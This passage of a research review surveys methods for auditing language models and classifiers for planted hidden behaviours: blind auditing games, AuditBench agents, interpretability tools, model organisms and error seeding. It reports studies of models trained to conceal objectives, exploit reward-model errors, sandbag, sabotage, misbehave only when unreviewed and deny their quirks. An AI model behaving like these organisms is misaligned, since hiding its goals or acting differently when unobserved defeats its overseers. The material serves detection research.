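The logit lens mostly showed that the question was about a car with certain fields, which the auditor already knew. The sparse autoencoders had a similar problem. For one version, the descriptions of the active features mentioned the car's condition about 123 times per input when the rule used condition and about 110 times when it didn't. An auditor could easily have concluded that condition mattered even when the rule didn't use it. The descriptions never mentioned colour.

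These scores are fairly crude for some tools. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers counted the features whose written descriptions mention a field, so they would miss a feature that reflected the decision but was poorly described. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma model, although mixing general text into the models' training to keep them closer to the original didn't help. The logit lens's results may depend more on how the models were trained. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by another method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability.

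Even plain gradients could mislead an auditor who had only one model. On average, price scored 45.6 when the rule ignored it, while brand scored 41.9 when the rule used it. The method separates relevant from irrelevant fields well when it compares the same field across models with different rules, but an auditor usually has no such models. Relevance patching has less of this problem, since its average score for an unused price was 7.3, below its average for every field that a rule used.

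### One hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a blind auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models and to keep this objective secret. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and it sometimes gives high scores to answers that people don't want. Four teams used auditing tools to look for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

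This is encouraging, because nobody gave the teams a list of options. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how often a team would find a different planted objective. The objective in this model also affected many kinds of answers, so the teams had many chances to notice one of its effects. A shortcut that depends on one cue might affect far fewer answers.

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The rate may be lower on a new model,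 because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

Interpretability tools and the search tool were both key to the agent's success, so the game was more favourable to white-box tools than Pando was. However, an auditor from outside the company might not have the training data to search.

Anthropic also built an agent that designs tests for a behaviour someone has already described. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks and behaviours differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 42%. But as with known and unknown cues in image networks, the gap suggests that confirming a suspected behaviour is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

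Other blind games have had mixed results. *AuditBench* notes that chat-style access was not enough to identify the deliberately underperforming models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). That paper points out that a game with one team of auditors can't provide a detection rate, and that later success by people who know which models underperform on purpose is weak evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent correctly classified all five models, while the agent alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

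### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

AuditBench replaced the single objective with 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, and trained all 56 models not to admit what they do. Some behaviours, such as flattery or attempts to build an emotional bond with the user, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of foreign policy, depend on the subject.

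The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best ones available now. It could always chat with the model under test, and sometimes had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

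With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which gives the model many pieces of ordinary text to continue outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. A similar tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%. The white-box tools did worse than these two, although some helped with versions that were easier to audit. One white-box tool, which is meant to push the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

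Neither 35.5% nor 58.0% is a recovery rate for shortcuts. A list of ten common chatbot faults might well include flattery, and it would then count as a success on every flattery model even if the agent had never spoken to one. The score doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and it includes no clean models, so it provides no false-alarm rate. In practice, someone would have to check all ten guesses, most of which would usually be wrong. The benchmark covers only 14 behaviours, and repeated attempts don't make it more varied.

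The behaviour most like a shortcut is "contextual optimism", in which a model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The cue is the user's employer, which should have no bearing on the quality of their work. The agent rarely found this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. By contrast, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts.

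One tool did expose the cue. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made that claim in conversation and compared the answers with those for users from other AI companies. It identified the behaviour without a list of options in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This success may depend on how the researchers planted the cue, since the invented users resembled those in the model's training data. An ordinary model might not repeat a cue so readily.

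### Evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured evidence quality in two ways without running a full investigation. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In the other, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it.

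The second test looks for a known cue, whereas the agent has to recognise the same evidence without knowing what to look for. A feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" looks revealing to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. Agents that saw such features asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this cheating. Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem with people, who often saw the right group of photos but described it wrongly.

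Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the attempts where they could have the model continue ordinary text, they never did. The successful version of this tool generated the texts automatically, so the agent didn't have to think of good ones. Without that help, the technique was no better than chat alone, so a benchmark that gave agents only the basic version would have made the technique look useless.

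Other tools distracted the agent. One provided summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that looks mainly for serious misconduct such as sabotage. In attempts where the agent read these summaries, it asked the model only about a third as many questions as with chat alone, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It succeeded in 30.9% of the attempts where it read them, a lower rate than with chat alone. It found one behaviour more often, a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, but it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 with chat alone.

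The honesty tool failed differently. It often made models confess to misconduct they had never engaged in, and the agent wasted time investigating. These false alarms are in one respect worse than the extra highlights on a heat map, because a confession is easier to mistake for a conclusion.

Pando reduces the tool-to-agent gap by giving the tool's output directly to the auditor with instructions on how to read it. This makes it a better test of the information in a tool's output, while AuditBench is a better test of whether an agent would use that information. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably narrow the gap, but it couldn't extract a rule from an output that contains no trace of it.

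### Newer tools

The ranking of tools on AuditBench has already changed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) introduced a new version of the honesty tool and tested it on the half of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. With the new version, the agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% with the original. As with gradients for text classifiers, a poor result for one version of a tool was not a good reason to reject the whole approach.

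In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such models describe what they have learned. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of attempts with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. These figures apparently come from the version of the benchmark from before Sheshadri and colleagues corrected a data error and retrained some of the models, so they can't be compared directly with the 58.0% above.

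The add-on described the planted behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, which suggests another gap between the evidence and the agent's conclusions. Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 learned habits, but never stated the objective behind them. It also raised false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of its answers about models that didn't.

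A method from November 2026 can detect a behaviour even if the auditor never finds the cue that triggers it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attempts to expose the behaviour by other means produced it about as often in sound models as in faulty ones.

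The researchers then gave each model a small amount of extra training on open examples of the behaviour, without the cue, and let only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere more quickly than a sound model did. They measure this with

$$R=\frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p \text{ of the parameters}}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

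A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. The method worked on an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the training examples were merely related to the planted behaviour.

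To use the method, the auditor must already suspect roughly what the model does, and needs a sound model or some unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not tested it against other tools in a realistic audit. For a shortcut, the method would also leave the trigger unidentified. It might reveal that a medical model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis too readily, but the auditor would still have to find out that this happens when the patient is a woman.

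## How the way of planting changes the result

To plant the arthritis shortcut, Wang and colleagues trained a language model on 2,000 synthetic medical questions. A medical model that learned the same bias by accident would have picked it up from a small part of a much larger and more varied training set. The two models might store the shortcut differently, so a tool that finds it in one could miss it in the other. Testing this directly would require accidental shortcuts that researchers have already identified, and these are scarce. But researchers have planted the same behaviour in several ways, and whether a tool finds it can depend on the method they used.

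### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built on seven language models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Others had learned to give harmful advice, to love cats or to keep a word secret. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

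$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Here *h<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the activation at the middle layer for token *j* of text *x<sub>i</sub>*.

The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, but the average difference often revealed it. The researchers translated the difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. With the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An agent given these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

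If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its training error through a constant bias towards cake. Minder and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting. When they removed the average difference from a model's activations, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. A constant bias towards one subject wouldn't reduce training error if the training data covered many subjects, so a tool that succeeds by detecting this bias may fail on an ordinary model.

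Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes also stopped the model from learning the planted behaviour properly. A weaker behaviour may be harder to detect just because it is weaker, so a fair comparison has to keep the behaviour equally strong with and without the mixing.

### The same quirk, trained seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when the subject is food, and bringing up submarines when the subject is military. Most of the models started from OLMo 2 1B, a small language model whose whole training history is public.

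The researchers used three kinds of training data:

- Transcripts are example answers that show the quirk, which the model learns to reproduce.
- Documents are synthetic articles, advertisements and other texts that contain the quirk indirectly.
- Preference pairs consist of an answer with the quirk and an answer without it. The model learns to favour the first through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

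They trained the finished OLMo model on each kind of data, once with the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added, which makes six methods. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they changed or added less than 2.5% of the data in a stage of OLMo's original training, which used 378,301 preference pairs, and then repeated that stage. The model learns the quirk as a small part of ordinary training, which is closer to how it might learn one by accident. The suite has 61 models, including repeats on a second base model, Gemma 3 1B, and repeats with other data and data orders.

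The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to match the strength of each quirk. On relevant questions, the OLMo cake models stated a false fact in 23% to 31% of answers, the Italian food models showed their preference in 9% to 15%, and the submarine models mentioned submarines in 75% to 81%. On unrelated questions, the quirks appeared 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also had a language model try to guess each quirk from ordinary answers to unrelated questions. It guessed too well for the submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

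They then tested four white-box tools on the difference between each model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The second, steering, adds the difference to the activations while the model writes, as Minder and colleagues did. The last two are the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant that corrects for changes between layers. Both translate the difference into words. A language model that didn't know the quirk had to name it from the results of the oracle or steering. For the lenses, a judge that knew the quirk picked out the relevant words, so the lens scores come from a known-cue test.

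The tools' success varied greatly with the training method used to plant the quirk. In the submarine models, the logit lens gave submarine-related words 68.7% of the probability after training on transcripts alone, but only 3.4% after integrated DPO. The method that made the quirk easiest for the auditor to find also differed between quirks. In the cake models, the lens gave relevant words just over 2% after training on documents and at most 0.2% after any other method. The ranking of methods sometimes changed again on Gemma.

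Integrated DPO had the most consistent effect, producing the lowest or second-lowest scores for the oracle and steering with nearly every quirk and both base models. One exception is the logit lens, where the integrated version scored highest of the Italian food models. But that score came from layer 7, where the researchers found no Italian food reading above their noise threshold.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a quirk becomes harder to detect when its training signal is spread through a broader learning process. The amounts of data fit this explanation. One Italian food model learned its quirk from 224 documents that all carried it, while the integrated version learned it from about 4,500 altered pairs among hundreds of thousands. The rest of the DPO stage can't explain the gap by itself, because the earlier checkpoint predates that stage and every OLMo model's difference from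 the checkpoint includes it.

The style of the planted text seems to matter too. The researchers trained 96 "student" models on answers written by a quirky model built on the other base model. The oracle led to the right quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained models, compared with 41.1% on the trained models themselves. For students of models trained with DPO, the rate was 5.6%. These rates were low even though all the students learned from transcripts, a method that had left some quirks very easy to read. The researchers attribute this to the students learning from another model's ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of specially written training data. A tool that depends on this style would do better in a planted test than in a real audit.

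Mixing in unrelated data hid quirks less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two, and made little difference in four. Matching models on quirk strength may explain part of the disagreement. The cake model trained with mixed DPO data needed 13,504 examples to reach the same strength as one trained on 2,688 examples of quirk data alone. Some of Minder and colleagues' mixed models may therefore have been harder to read because they had learned the quirk less strongly.

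The tools generally did worse without the earlier checkpoint for comparison, and an auditor of a finished model often doesn't have one. But all these models are small, and the quirks are benign. The researchers tested the effect of data order only on the cake quirk, which the tools read poorly, so the scores had little room to vary.

### What makes a sound test model

Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators should check more than the planted behaviour, because training can damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Their criteria require the behaviour to depend on the cue, the model organism to keep the original model's abilities, and its reasoning and activations to look natural. They measure abilities with tests of general knowledge, conversation and, where relevant, medicine.

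For reasoning, a judge tries to tell the organism's written solutions to maths problems from the original model's. If the judge is right in a share *d* of cases, the score is

$$\text{naturalness}=\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

The score is a perfect 1 when the judge can only guess and is therefore right half the time. For activations, the researchers use Minder and colleagues' method and count how many of the resulting words relate to the planted behaviour.

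The researchers applied these criteria to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, which have hidden decision trees. The judge could identify the models' reasoning about 77% of the time, which gave them a naturalness score of only 0.47. Their conversation scores were 86% of the original model's. The researchers then used DPO to train 80 replacements on the same rules, requiring at least 95% accuracy. The average naturalness score rose to 0.88, and the conversation score rose to 94% of the original model's. So the training method, rather than the rules, caused most of the damage.

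Researchers repeated Pando's audits with nine tools and baselines and found that the most reliable link was between regained ability and a more useful logit lens. Changes in the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. The link for circuit tracing was also significant, but it could disappear when the researchers left out a single model. For the other tools, no link remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

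In one model, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand. Across six cases where the model rejected a BMW, the word "BMW" appeared among the lens's ten highest-ranked words 13 times before retraining and 64 times after. Before retraining, the auditor usually recovered a rule based only on price, which was 56% accurate. After retraining, the recovered rule usually included the brand and was about 75% accurate. The researchers chose this model as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was in general.

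Comparing only the original Pando models would have been misleading, because some of their planted rules were simpler than their depth suggested. Different branches of a decision tree could end in the same answer, and on the 100 inputs used in each audit, one field was enough to reproduce ten of the 20 depth-two rules. Such rules are easy to find and also do less damage to a model's general abilities when it learns them. This is why the models with better general abilities were easier to audit with most of the tools. They were also easier for auditors who saw only ten examples of the model's decisions. General ability couldn't have helped those auditors, because all ten examples followed the planted rule.

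The links between ability and auditing success disappeared when Wang and colleagues allowed for this. They consider the before-and-after comparison safe because it compares each rule with itself. That removes much of the problem, but a rule's complexity could still affect both how much ability its model had to regain and how much the auditor could improve.

### Three shortcuts in clinical reasoning

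Wang and colleagues planted their medical shortcuts in Llama 3.1 8B. They required each model to choose the biased answer often enough with the cue and rarely enough without it, and only 163 of 603 candidates passed. The candidates included weakened versions, made by moving a trained model's weights part of the way back toward those of the original model. Excluding these versions, 105 of 288 passed.

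| Planted shortcut | Original model, with / without cue | Required rates, with / without cue | Candidates that passed | Reasoning that used the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% / 2.4% | At least 75% / at most 5% | 59 of 162 | 44% |
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 29.6% / 22.8% | At least 60% / at most 30% | 43 of 279 | 9% |
| Asian patient, low dose | 25.6% / 24.4% | At least 60% / at most 30% | 61 of 162 | 79% |

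The last column covers biased answers where the model also wrote out its reasoning. The researchers had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so they did not plant this reasoning.

An agent based on Gemma 4 31B then audited all 163 models. It started with ten of a model's answers, three of them to questions with the cue, and could ask further questions. It was told that the model might have a clinical bias, but not which one. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. Race was the easiest shortcut to identify and age the hardest, the same order as in the last column. Without white-box tools, the agent tended to do better on models whose reasoning used the cue more often, with a correlation of 0.79 across the models.

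All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race shortcut, where it needed help least. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the average score on the age shortcut by 0.21. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium without testing the patient's age. Without white-box tools, the agent gave up after an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent auditor might find more.

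These models had almost none of the traces that Minder and colleagues found. Without mixed-in conversations, about 1% or less of the words from the activation differences related to the planted bias. The figure for Pando was about 1.4%. These traces are therefore unlikely to have inflated the white-box results in either suite.

It also means mixing in ordinary conversations had nothing to fix. Mixing made the clinical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one mixture, they used bullet points in 11.1% of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing by default and recommend DPO followed by a partial return to the original weights.

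### Are realistic models harder or easier to read?

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made quirks harder to detect. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the same OLMo models and found that quirks were more legible to the logit lens in models that had kept more of their original abilities. The correlation between legibility and general knowledge was 0.76. They call this counterintuitive because one might expect a more natural model to be harder to audit.

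Szablewski and colleagues' main scores come from reading the difference from an earlier checkpoint, while the 0.76 comes from reading the finished model's activations alone. Szablewski and colleagues report both kinds of reading for the submarine models. The table gives the share of probability on relevant words, at the layer where each kind of reading was strongest.

| Training | Difference from earlier checkpoint, last layer | Finished model alone, layer 7 |
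|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 3.4% | 0.081% |
| DPO, mixed data | 9.5% | 0.051% |
| DPO, quirk data alone | 20.8% | 0.054% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 16.2% | 0.024% |
| Transcripts, quirk data alone | 68.7% | 0.024% |

The integrated model is the hardest to read in the first column and the easiest in the second, so both papers' findings can be true of the same model. Using readings of the difference, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between general knowledge and legibility (0.16). For the activation oracle, the correlations were slightly negative and also not significant.

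The second column is weak evidence that an auditor could find anything. Every figure is below 0.1%, and Szablewski and colleagues report that none of the layer-7 readings from finished models exceeded their noise threshold. The most common "relevant" word in the integrated model was "/sub", a fragment that also occurs in web addresses and HTML code. Wang and colleagues' list doesn't include the original OLMo model, which might produce some of the same fragments.

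The correlation of 0.76 also mostly reflects the difference between DPO and the other two kinds of training. If we pick one DPO model and one other model at random, and adjust for the quirk, the DPO model has a 90% chance of scoring higher on general knowledge and a 96% chance of being more legible. We can't conclude from the correlation that keeping a model's abilities makes its quirk easier to read, because DPO could affect both separately.

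Wang and colleagues' criteria also don't capture what made integrated DPO different. The integrated submarine model scored 5.19 for conversation and the one trained afterwards on preference pairs alone scored 5.24, both close to the original's 5.34. Neither had detectable traces under the activation measure. The two models are about equally natural by these measures, yet the figure in the first column is 3.4% for one and 20.8% for the other. Wang and colleagues call a model realistic if it resembles the original model, whereas the other paper does so if the training resembled ordinary development.

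The results from the clinical models don't support a general rule either. Among models with the race shortcut, those with better medical accuracy produced more relevant words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with the sex shortcut, those with better conversation scores produced fewer (−0.40). Of the 60 correlations the researchers calculated between the validation scores and the agent's final score, only one was significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was negative.

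I think the retrained Pando models are the best evidence that a less damaged model can be easier to interpret, because each rule can be compared before and after retraining. But this evidence comes from the logit lens, which gave no benefit beyond the examples in Pando's original tests. Szablewski and colleagues' result is more worrying for auditors, because the tools that struggled with integrated training did so even with the advantage of an earlier checkpoint.

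### Mislabelling and correlation in image classifiers

Researchers can plant faults in image classifiers by mislabelling training images or by adding a shortcut. Plumb and colleagues mislabelled images because this was the most reliable way to create the blindspots they wanted. If every zebra in the training data has the label "no animal", the network must learn to recognise zebras to give them that label. A network that relies on a hospital tag gets untagged pre-puberty hands wrong because the tag is missing, so it doesn't have to recognise those hands as a group. Mislabelling may therefore produce tighter clusters of mistakes than a shortcut does, especially in the network's activations.

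In the closest available comparison, on the public version of the Domino benchmark, all four slice finders that Yu and colleagues tested also scored lower on slices planted by correlation than on slices planted with wrong labels, by 3 to 16 percentage points. But the two kinds of slices also differed in size and in how badly the models did on them, so the planting method may not be the only reason for the gaps. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether mislabelled blindspots differ from natural ones.

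Neither method guarantees that a network will learn the fault. Plumb and colleagues had to discard the photo networks that did not, and these were not a random selection. When the researchers planted one blindspot per network, 54% of the blindspots learned were specific ones, such as elephants with people, but the share fell to 40% when they planted three. Discarding the failed networks therefore leaves a larger share of broad blindspots, which are easier to find, and favours tools that are good at finding them. To separate the effect of the number of blindspots from that of their specificity, the researchers built further sets of networks in which they varied only one of the two.

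Even a network that passes the check may have learned something narrower than intended. For example, it might do badly on photos of elephants with people only because it fails when the people stand in front of the elephants. A slice finder that returned exactly those photos would have found the real fault, but the evaluation could count this as a miss if those photos made up too little of the planted group.

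Selection also affects the language model tests. Pando includes only models that follow their rule closely, and Wang and colleagues discarded most of their clinical candidates. These tests therefore measure how well tools find shortcuts that models follow consistently, whereas a model might follow an accidental shortcut only some of the time.

Natural faults in a photo classifier may also take up some of the ten slices a tool can return. In language models, a planted habit can strengthen one that was already there. The original OLMo model mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers to the military questions. The original Llama model chose aggressive treatment somewhat more often for young patients than for others, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance. If the gap is real, the auditors of the age shortcut were looking for a stronger version of a bias the model already had.

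## What a clean audit says about shortcuts nobody planted

When a discovery tool finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may have no shortcut, or the tool may have missed one. The main evidence of how often tools miss shortcuts comes from tests with planted shortcuts. Bayes' rule can convert that miss rate into the probability that the model has a shortcut anyway, but it's hard to justify using a rate from planted shortcuts for natural ones.

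### How far a clean result should lower the estimate

The auditor starts with a prior, π, which is the estimated probability of a shortcut before the audit. If the audit reveals a shortcut with probability *d* when there is one, and raises a false alarm with probability *f* when there isn't, then

$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{nothing reported})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If 100 of 200 models have a shortcut, a tool that detects 36% of shortcuts and never raises a false alarm will report nothing for 64 of the faulty models and all 100 sound ones. So 64 of the 164 models with a clean result, or 39%, have a shortcut. If the tool detects 88% of shortcuts, this falls to 12 of 112, or 11%.

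The probability of a shortcut after a clean result depends as much on the prior as on the tool. This table gives that probability, again assuming no false alarms.

| Detection rate | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 7% | 39% | 85% |
| 88% | 1% | 11% | 52% |

An auditor may have good reason to suspect a shortcut, such as training images that all came from one hospital. If the better tool then finds no shortcut, the auditor should still put the chance that one exists at about 50%.

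The two detection rates are only illustrative, because neither is the probability that an audit of one model reveals its shortcut. Domino's 36% is the share of planted slices it identified in its original benchmark, and PlaneSpot's 88% is the share of blindspots it found in pictures of simple shapes. Slice finders usually return some slices whatever the model is like, so an audit is clean when a person has looked through them and seen nothing worth pursuing. The *d* in the formula therefore has to account for the person's errors as well as the tool's, and people often misread slices.

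False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. Suppose the tool that flags 36% of faulty models also flags 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 models of each kind, it reports nothing for 64 faulty models and 70 sound ones, so a clean result only lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 48%. An auditor who checks every report and dismisses the false ones can lower that probability to about 39%.

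A model may also have several shortcuts. If it has three, and the tool has a 36% chance of finding each one independently, the tool will find at least one 74% of the time but all three only 5% of the time. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against several shortcuts than against a single one. And because the tool would usually miss at least one of the three, finding and fixing one shortcut doesn't mean the model has none left.

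### What a second tool adds

If two tools each miss 64% of shortcuts and their misses are independent, both will miss 41%. With a prior of 50% and no false alarms, two clean results then leave a 29% chance of a shortcut. If the second tool misses everything the first one misses, the combined miss rate stays at 64% and the chance is 39%, the same as after one clean result. Benchmarks usually score each tool separately, so they don't show where a pair of tools falls between these two cases.

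Different tools clearly miss some of the same shortcuts. All four attribution methods in the hospital-tag experiments failed on the blurred background. If a shortcut causes no mistakes in the test data, running ten slice finders instead of one will not reveal it.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that a rule-based program and a language model together were better than either alone at finding faults in scientific datasets. On reported results, the program added nothing to the language model's findings, partly because the model's prompt already included what the program had flagged. The program compared each report with its results file and log, so it couldn't detect a fabricated number that was the same in all three. The language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications. This suggests choosing a second tool that uses different evidence from the first. For example, a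 search through heat maps could be followed by a test on another hospital's images.

### Error seeding

Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits the technique, called error seeding, to Harlan Mills, who described it at IBM in 1972. One member of a team plants *S* faults in a program, and the others look for faults without knowing where they are. If they find *s* of the planted faults and *n* natural ones, the estimated number of natural faults is

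$$N=\frac{S\,n}{s}$$

Suppose the team plants 20 faults, and the testers find eight of them along with six natural ones. They found 40% of the planted faults, so if they also found 40% of the natural ones, there were 15 natural faults and nine remain.

This estimate is useless for a clean audit, because when *n* is zero, *N* is zero whether the testers found 19 of the 20 planted faults or only one. Pfleeger gives a second calculation that does apply. If testers find all *S* planted faults and no natural ones, the confidence that the program has no natural faults is *S*/(*S* + 1). That is 91% for ten planted faults, and reaching 98% takes 49. The 91% comes from the fact that a single natural fault, if it were as easy to find as the ten planted ones, would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the last that testers came across. Pfleeger treats the 91% as the probability that the program has no natural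 faults, but that probability also depends on the prior. With a 50% prior that there are none, and only one possible fault, it would be 92%.

Both calculations assume that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. Pfleeger points out that it's hard to plant typical faults before knowing which ones are typical. Records from similar past projects can help, but projects that look similar may differ in unexpected ways.

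The estimate is too low if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, and too high if they are harder. In the example, suppose the testers find 40% of planted faults but only 20% of natural ones. The six natural faults they found are then 20% of 30, so 24 remain instead of the estimated nine.

Software engineers have studied whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports on 408 versions of 17 independently written programs, each with one planted error. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find overall, but the difficulty varied widely within each type. Occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that faults made by automatic changes to the code resembled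 real ones, while faults that engineers had planted by hand seemed harder to detect. However, all the real faults came from one program and all the hand-planted ones from seven others, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap.

An average can also hide a kind of fault that planting never imitates. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, they found artificial faults linked closely enough that tests for the artificial faults would also catch the real one. Another 10% would need new or improved ways of making artificial faults. The remaining 17% had no such link, which the researchers regard as an inherent limit of the method. The planting tool also matters a great deal. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults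 in Mutation Testing* compared four tools and found that their artificial faults resembled from about 10% to 76% of real faults in behaviour, depending on the tool.

The most worrying result for auditors comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers for more than 83 years of total processor time. The fuzzers found over 800 planted bugs in 16 programs, but none of at least 50 natural bugs that other people had already reported in the same software. Error seeding assumes that tools find natural and planted bugs at the same rate, so it would have estimated that the software had no natural bugs.

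The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fuzzers, because most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that the researchers hadn't switched on, and 17 needed different command-line settings. But the fuzzers also missed two bugs that didn't need the memory checker, both in a program that identifies file types. To reach them, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the code it covered easily. In the three programs with known natural bugs, about 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from easily covered code, because the planting tool could only put bugs along a known route.

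Bundt and colleagues add that people had already tested these programs heavily, so the easy natural bugs were probably gone. The same may be true of a machine-learning model. If its developers have already fixed the shortcuts that ordinary testing revealed, the remaining ones will be harder to find than a typical natural shortcut, and probably harder than a pasted tag.

### Whether failure on an easy test carries over

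Zhong and colleagues make a more modest inference from Pando, their benchmark of hidden decision trees. They accept that success on Pando doesn't guarantee success in a real audit. But they argue that tools that do poorly in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve the harder real problem, so failures on Pando are informative "as a lower bound" on that problem's difficulty.

If a tool fails on an easier test, we can infer that it will fail on the real task when the real task is harder in every way that matters to the tool. Going from known to unknown cues comes close to meeting that condition. If an engineer who suspects that a model relies on blurred backgrounds can't confirm it with a heat map, an engineer who doesn't suspect it won't discover it that way.

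Pando and a real audit aren't related in this way. Pando is easier in that its inputs have ten named fields and the rule uses at most four of them. But some tools may find parts of it harder than a real audit:

- The auditors saw ten random inputs and couldn't choose any themselves. A real auditor with access to the model can try thousands of inputs and follow up on odd answers. Zhong and colleagues got the same ranking of tools with three to 50 inputs, but didn't test auditors who choose their own.
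- The researchers planted the rules in a two-billion-parameter model by training a small set of added weights. Other researchers later retrained some of the models with a different method, and the logit lens became more useful.
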